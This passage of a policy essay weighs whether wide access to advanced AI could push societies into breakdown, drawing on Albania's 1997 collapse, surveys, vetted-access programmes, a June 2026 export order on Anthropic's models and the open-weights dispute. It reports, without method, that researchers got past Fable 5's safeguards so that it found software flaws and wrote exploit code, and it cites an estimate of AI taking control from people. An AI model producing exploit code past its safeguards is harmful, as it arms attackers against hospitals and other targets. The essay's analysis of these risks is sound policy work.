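
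The table of damage and repair shows that the mechanism is coherent, because gradual damage can leave a country unable to survive a shock it would once have withstood. However, only some of these harms depend on wide access. Criminals and propagandists can cause manipulation and insecurity with tools anyone can get. But governments do most of the surveillance, and Kasirzadeh attributes part of the economic harm to a handful of technology companies that control AI. Restricting access could make both the surveillance and the economic harm worse.

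Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, which is why a Covid-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But interconnection also makes it easier to get help, as Costa Rica did. The reply is strongest for a crisis that hits every country at once, because nobody could then help.

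The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes the account more realistic, and proposes using monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds. Until someone finds them, the account seems hard to disprove, because a society that hasn't collapsed may not have reached them yet.

### Albania in 1997

In Albania, harm built up for years and then order broke down within weeks. After communism ended in 1991, companies began to offer very high interest and paid early savers with later savers' money. By November 1996, one was promising to treble deposits in three months. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis, 2000) reports that farmers sold their livestock to invest and that about two-thirds of the population took part. Figures in his longer paper, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000),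 suggest 51 per cent, or less if people who used more than one scheme were counted twice.

The first scheme defaulted on 19 November 1996. In January another, Gjallica, went bankrupt, and riots broke out in Vlorë, the southern city where it was based. Gjallica owed its savers about $6,000 each on average, roughly eight times the country's annual income per person. By March the government had lost control of the south. Most of the army and police had deserted, and people had looted nearly a million weapons from the armouries. Rioters burned tax offices and customs posts, so the state lost much of its income. The government resigned on 8 March, and about 2,000 people died in the violence.

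Lost savings only partly explain the breakdown in Albania. Russia's MMM and Romania's Caritas, two pyramid schemes that collapsed in 1994, also cost a great many people their money, and neither collapse brought down a government. Albania's schemes were much bigger relative to its economy, and people had reason to hold the state responsible. Several of the companies running the schemes had paid for the ruling party's election campaign, and in November 1996 the prime minister accepted a medal from the largest of them. Many Albanians also believed that the party had rigged the May 1996 election, so they doubted they could vote the government out. Once the police and soldiers left their posts, nobody could restore order.

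Albania recovered quickly, so even this case falls short of breakdown. The opposition joined an interim government, an Italian-led force of about 7,000 soldiers arrived in April, and voters elected a new parliament in June. Output fell by 7 per cent in 1997 and rose by 8 per cent in 1998.

AI-assisted fraud hasn't resembled this so far. It takes money from a small share of people at different times, and most victims blame the thief or the bank. A closer parallel would be an attack that froze most people's savings on the same day in a country whose citizens already believed their leaders were corrupt.

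### Did phones and mobile internet cause unrest?

The spread of mobile phones gives some evidence of what happens when a powerful communication tool reaches nearly everyone. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared protests in African areas with and without a phone signal from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies might have built masts first where protest was already likely, so they also used differences in lightning frequency, which affects how quickly networks are built, to isolate the effect of phones. Phones increased protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to protest about and less to lose by missing work.

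Mobile internet also affected trust in government. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G coverage from 2008 to 2017. Approval of governments fell on average as coverage spread, but only where the state didn't censor the internet. This was partly because people learned about real corruption. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

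Neither finding amounts to breakdown. A protest may be a legitimate response to bad government, and citizens who trust a corrupt leader less have become better informed. Voting a government out changes it without disorder. Whether protest leads to war depends largely on how the state responds. In 2011 protesters in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria used similar phones and social media, but only Libya and Syria fell into civil war.

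These studies suggest that AI will have its largest effect on unrest where people already have strong grievances. Unlike a phone signal, AI can invent evidence of corruption as easily as it can help people find real evidence. If invented scandals lowered trust, they would do harm without giving voters any true information.

### What experts expect

A survey of AI experts, published in June 2026, gives alarming figures, but the experts were not asked about societal breakdown. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible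 to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nobody takes new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Power centralisation | 18 per cent | 11 per cent |
| False information | 12.8 per cent | 5 to 10 per cent |

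The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody takes new measures. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to something such as democracy. The financial threshold is only about 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output, so an expert could reasonably have called a very expensive cyberattack a catastrophe even while expecting every government to stay in control.

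Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to do that. Most came from Europe or North America, and the organisers chose them for their knowledge of AI risk and did not require a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe that kills some 800 million people. The risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters twice. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both governments' autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools, so the 21 per cent is weak evidence about wide access in particular.

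A better survey would solve only part of the problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list all the disasters AI might cause, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Drug regulators, by contrast, already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out only how often a new drug causes it. The paper also warns against judging future risks only by past experience, which is a fair objection to relying on old blackouts and riots. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurers separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already estimate losses from imagined terrorist attacks. Kasirzadeh's story could serve as a starting point, but nobody has yet estimated the chance of each event in it.

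### Which route has the best support?

**A cascade** is the best-supported route to temporary disorder, since accidents have caused many cascades and hackers disabled much of Costa Rica's government without advanced AI. There is much less evidence that a cascade could lead to breakdown. Attackers would have to spend weeks or months disabling services faster than crews could restore them, and no group has done that to a whole country by hacking alone.

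**Slow erosion followed by a shock** is the best-supported route to a breakdown of order, because it happened in Albania. AI's role in this route is still conjecture. Courts with too many filings and customers who ignore their bank's calls are far less serious than soldiers deserting. The danger is greatest where people reject the government's authority, the state is short of money and no ally is ready to help.

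In such a country, a bank run is one plausible trigger. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, after accurate news of its losses spread online. The panic eased after the American authorities promised, three days later, that every depositor would be repaid. False rumours made with AI about several banks could start a similar run, and a government that lacked money or credibility might be unable to stop it.

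**A single catastrophe** is the most speculative route to breakdown. Nobody has shown that AI can guide a small group through making a pandemic weapon, and societies have survived terrible epidemics. The risk still deserves serious attention because a few people with such a weapon could overwhelm even a well-governed country, and its neighbours might be too badly affected to help.

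## Would restricting access, or preparing for it, leave society safer?

Restricting access to the strongest models can make society safer for some months if defenders use the time, but it helps much less once a comparable model's weights are public. Releasing everything openly gives up that time and probably raises the risk of an engineered epidemic, though it also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control what everyone else can do. Better defences help under either policy, but someone has to fund and finish them before attackers catch up.

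Wide access to advanced AI could make disorder more likely and still be the best choice, if the alternatives are more dangerous or don't work.

### Giving defenders the best tools first

Under vetted access, a developer offers its model's most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's ordinary models block most hacking work, but security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Another programme, Project Glasswing, gives Anthropic's Mythos models to organisations that look after critical software. By October 2026 it had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

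OpenAI did something similar with Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies, according to Fortune (2026).

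The case for vetted access is strongest in software. In the earlier illustration with 100 flaws, giving only defenders a better tool cut the number attackers could use from 25 to 5.

The main objection is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's choices without knowing whom it chose, and Fortune reports that the company sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to favour customers who pay well. A rural hospital or small water company is unlikely to apply, so it would benefit mainly through its software suppliers. Finding 129,000 flaws therefore protects the public only to the extent that suppliers and owners fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger, most of the flaws the company had reported were still not marked as fixed in November.

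### Withholding what the models discover

Companies can also restrict access to a dangerous discovery. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, protects bank payments, passwords and most internet traffic. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

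The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no patch can remove them. The remedy is to replace the affected systems with post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to spend several years making this change in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

This is a good case for temporary secrecy under the tests Shevlane and Dafoe proposed for publishing dangerous knowledge, because a complete remedy exists but takes a long time to install. How much secrecy helps depends on how fast everyone else replaces their cryptography. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody hostile finds the same weaknesses. An organisation that takes seven months to replace its cryptography has a 30 per cent chance of finishing too late, and one that takes three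 years has an 84 per cent chance.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that cryptography has become strong because people openly try to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard among cryptographers. The joint statement cites Goldwasser with approval, so the two companies and Goldwasser agree about research, though they could still come to disagree about how long the findings should stay secret.

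Secrecy also has a drawback that the statement omits. Independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and an organisation with limited money can't tell which of its systems to replace first. And new cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

### The order of June 2026

The US government tried a much blunter restriction in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Committee on US-China Relations, this was the first time a government had controlled a leading AI model itself rather than the chips it runs on. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

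| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai released the GLM-5.2 weights |
| 26 June | The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
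| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from two of its announcements. The first, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), says the order arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans too. The second, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes how the order ended. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* confirms that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls after the company added safeguards. Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) gives both dates for GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA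 (2026) lists the same day for the release of the weights.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

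If Anthropic's tests are right, the added risk that prompted the order was close to zero. Anthropic stood to gain from that result. But the government lifted the order in less than three weeks, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Foreigners could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, but it was weaker than Fable 5, so its release doesn't show that the order was pointless. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on a test of writing business documents, while Fable 5 scored 1,587. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, as in chess, GLM-5.2 would beat Fable 5 in about one comparison in seven. Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover, scored 1,356 on the same test, so most people who lost Fable 5 had a better substitute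 than GLM-5.2 from Fable 5's own developer. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with closed models from four months earlier. Z.ai must have trained it before it could have known about the order.

No government could switch off GLM-5.2, an assurance that no closed model could offer. A foreign hospital or bank choosing a model in July 2026 had good reason to value that more than a higher score. If such customers move to open-weight models, fewer people will use the services where a developer can watch for misuse.

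The order therefore shows that a government can shut down a closed model within hours, which might save lives if the danger were real. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing for two weeks or more. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear procedures and technical standards. Such a law would probably have harmed defenders less in this case, because officials would have compared Fable 5 with other models before acting.

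### The dispute over open weights

A month later, Kimi K3's launch started a wider argument about open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported on 24 July that the American government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that China was apparently considering its own export restrictions.

On the same day 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and let organisations keep control of their own data. The letter concedes that these models carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can take them back and modified copies are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and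 fix problems in a model they can inspect.

The signatories had commercial reasons to agree. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 sold access to a leading closed model. That criticism weakened within days, when Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, also signed. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists well over 200 organisations, but Anthropic isn't one of them.

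Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, they included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, added that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June. Both arguments are against restricting a model whose abilities people can get elsewhere, but in June Anthropic was defending a model that it could monitor and correct.

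Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban. He regards open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei wants three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
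- acting against large-scale distillation
- requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release

He disputes the letter's claim about defenders and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while protecting the public would take years. The letter's examples of defence all come from computing, so they don't answer this objection. The claim is reasonable for computing, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in suggests.

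Mandatory testing is the most promising of Amodei's measures for preventing misuse because it happens before a model is released, and nobody can reverse the release of an open model. Some people who oppose banning open models also support mandatory testing. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, for instance, a ban is a terrible idea, but developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

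Testing has two weaknesses. A model can pass and then become dangerous through further training, which is how Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for exploiting software flaws. Testers can partly allow for this by retraining the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. The harder problem is that every country with a capable developer has to take part, because one untested release would give everyone the weights. Amodei accepts this and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, since they threaten China too.

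The same test would also affect open and closed developers differently. If a model gives useful advice on making a virus, a closed developer can add a filter and release the model. An open-weight developer has to remove the ability from the model or keep the weights private. A fair testing law could therefore stop the release of the most capable open-weight models without mentioning them.

### Power in too few hands

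Harris is as worried about restricting access to AI as about letting it spread. If a few companies or states control AI that does much of the world's work, they could become far richer and more powerful than everyone else, and Harris doubts that anyone deserves that much trust. Under such control, courts and trains could keep running while a government used AI to watch its citizens and rig elections, so a policy that only minimises disorder could still produce a terrible result.

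Elizabeth Seger, who studies AI policy, argues that open models help prevent concentrated power. When anyone can run and adapt a good model, no company can set the price alone, decide which countries may use it or impose its own views on every user. The June order gives this argument practical support. A letter from one government department removed Fable 5 from all its users in an evening, although nobody had shown that those users had done anything wrong.

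However, access to a model is only one kind of power. In a 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about how companies develop and run it. Publishing a model's weights helps with use and, to some extent, with building, but it gives the public no say over what the leading companies do next. Those companies also keep their advantage in computing power, so they can run many more copies of a better model than a university or a small country can. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, another 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, concluded that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and recommended looking for other ways to spread influence over AI.

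Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. He argues that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Neither open releases nor restrictions on public downloads help prevent that.

How much a restriction concentrates power depends heavily on how long it lasts. If companies keep a new hacking ability from the public for six months, they gain a modest advantage. If only two companies are ever allowed to offer advanced AI, they and the governments that regulate them could gain lasting control over much of the economy. The risk of concentrating power is therefore a strong argument against permanent restriction and a much weaker one against a short delay with a fixed end, although governments don't always give up temporary powers on time.

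### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. His estimate is relative to a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed ones have good safeguards.

"In expectation" means averaged over possible outcomes. Greenblatt expects no deaths from this cause in most years, but sees a small chance of a pandemic that kills tens of millions. He estimates that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about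 a third of a point, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than Covid-19.

Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people with at least slight competence would attempt such an attack. A widely publicized early attack might also inspire others. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated 12,000 deaths a year from lone attackers, about an eighth as many. Both estimates depend on AI giving beginners substantial help, but the only large laboratory trial did not clearly find that models from mid-2025 did so.

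Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are as large, because most of them would remain if companies offered the same model as a closed service. He would count the release as harmful on those grounds alone.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that it would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the danger from later, far more capable AI systems. He thinks there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that such systems will one day take control from people. Averaging over possible outcomes by their likelihood, he estimates that AI will kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open weights let independent researchers study how models work inside and how to make them safer, and they let the public see what AI can do. If this reduces the later danger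 even slightly, it could save more than 100,000 lives.

The conclusion depends on how large that later danger is. The table shows how much one year of open release would have to reduce that danger to make up for 100,000 deaths, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

| Share of humanity that later AI disasters kill in expectation | Expected deaths | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 |
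| 1 per cent | 80 million | 1 part in 800 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 1 part in 8 |

With Greenblatt's estimate of the later danger, even a tiny benefit to safety research is enough to justify releasing open weights. For someone who thinks that danger is two thousand times smaller, open weights would need to remove an eighth of it, which is hard to believe. Open weights also help people outside the large companies build more capable AI, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. That harm could outweigh the benefit to safety research, in which case a release would increase both the immediate and the later danger.

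Greenblatt does not advocate releasing such models, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain. But he advises people mainly worried about AI taking control not to campaign against release. He would change his mind about models that can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons. His conclusion may therefore not apply to open-weight versions of the best models of late 2026.

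The estimate also depends on policy. Greenblatt thinks that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of AI ability. If screening removed 60 per cent of the risk and leaving out the data halved the rest, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to 20,000 a year. The benefit could shrink too, because companies could give independent safety researchers deep access to closed models without giving it to everyone.

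### What the law can still do after release

Once weights are public, the law can't remove every copy, but it can still affect the people and companies that handle them.

Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful before it releases a model, but that reason is weak for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of contributing to a $1 trillion epidemic. The expected harm is $3 billion a year, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is at most $30 million a year. A law could require the developer to buy insurance before release, from an insurer that has more money and a reason to check the model. Victims would still have to prove that attackers used that model, and an American court might have trouble collecting from a company in Beijing.

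Companies that host open-weight models are easier to regulate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to a model are often in the best position to act against misuse. Making hosts liable for ignoring clear signs of misuse would give them a reason to monitor their customers. A Lawfare article mentions a different idea, which is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That liability would depend on a model's origin, so a careless host of an American model would face no new penalty.

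Licensing can mean a developer's contract with its users or a government permit. Criminals ignore the terms of a developer's licence, and the MIT licence, under which Z.ai released GLM-5.2, allows almost any use. A government could require a permit to release a very capable model, host it commercially or run a large data centre. It could not realistically require one for every private copy, and this limit will matter more as models with today's abilities become small enough to run at home.

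Export controls have similar limits. They can slow the development of the next model by keeping chips from the company that wants to train it, and they can stop a company from serving foreign customers, as in June. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that once a model's weights are public, export controls can work only at certain points in the chain. Even the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, the first to propose controls on model weights, exempted weights that were already public.

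Export controls also do little about misuse at home, according to an analysis in Just Security, because an American who downloads an American model to attack an American hospital exports nothing. The same analysis argues that controls would force developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access as people know it. A second Just Security article argues that closing down American open-weight models would not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 already come from China, so controls on American releases would remove few of the most dangerous weights.

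### Using the time

The third approach is to assume that dangerous abilities will spread and try to reduce the damage they do. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 against treating AI like nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from spreading. The cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so a government would have to control more and more people to prevent the spread. Toner recommends using preparation time, which she calls "adaptation buffers", to get ready.

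Whether more time helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose attackers with a new tool would cost a country's hospitals $100 million a month until the hospitals isolate their old equipment, which takes a year. If the hospitals get five months' warning and start at once, they are exposed for seven months and lose $700 million. Restricting access for another three months would save them $300 million. But if they wait for the first attack to start, they lose $1.2 billion however long the warning was.

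In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories hoped to use "the defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Many of them sell security products or the AI that creates the need for those products, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported from September suggests that the warning was sound.

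*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation more exactly, as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability when a given number of people have it. Adaptive measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, whichever model a fraudster uses to clone a voice, a country can prosecute people who sell cloning services to fraudsters, banks can call customers back on a known number before making a large payment, and victims can get their money back.

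In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main response to AI risk, and that trying to stop the spread of advanced AI can make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep a dangerous ability secret, one leak is enough to remove that protection. They also think the model is often a poor place to stop misuse. When a model is asked to write a polite request for payment, nothing in the task shows whether the sender is an accountant or a thief, but an email service can detect that the same sender has written to 10,000 strangers.

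This argument is convincing for fraud and most hacking, where defenders can learn from early attacks. It is weaker for pandemics, because the first successful attack could kill millions before anyone learns from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave plenty of time to adapt. However, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to eight months, and a hospital may need longer than that to replace a scanner.

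For biology, society therefore has to make some adaptations before the danger arrives, and may need some restrictions until those adaptations are in place. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explores such a middle course, since its authors think current rules can't handle models that nobody can withdraw once released. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they propose combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society.

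In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed selectively speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better ventilation, secure software and ways to check information that don't rely on a central authority. He calls this "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. This approach is attractive because it reduces the danger from misuse without giving anyone more power over other people. For example, a filter that removes viruses from the air protects a school even if the government is corrupt.

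Some technologies, however, are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. The owner of a program that finds software flaws can use it to protect their own systems or to attack other people's. Clearly defensive technologies are often hard to sell, because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. If a landlord pays for cleaner air in an office and this prevents an outbreak, the whole city benefits. Governments would have to pay for much of this work or require it by law, years before anyone could be sure that it was necessary. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two, in case defences are not ready when a much more dangerous kind of AI appears.
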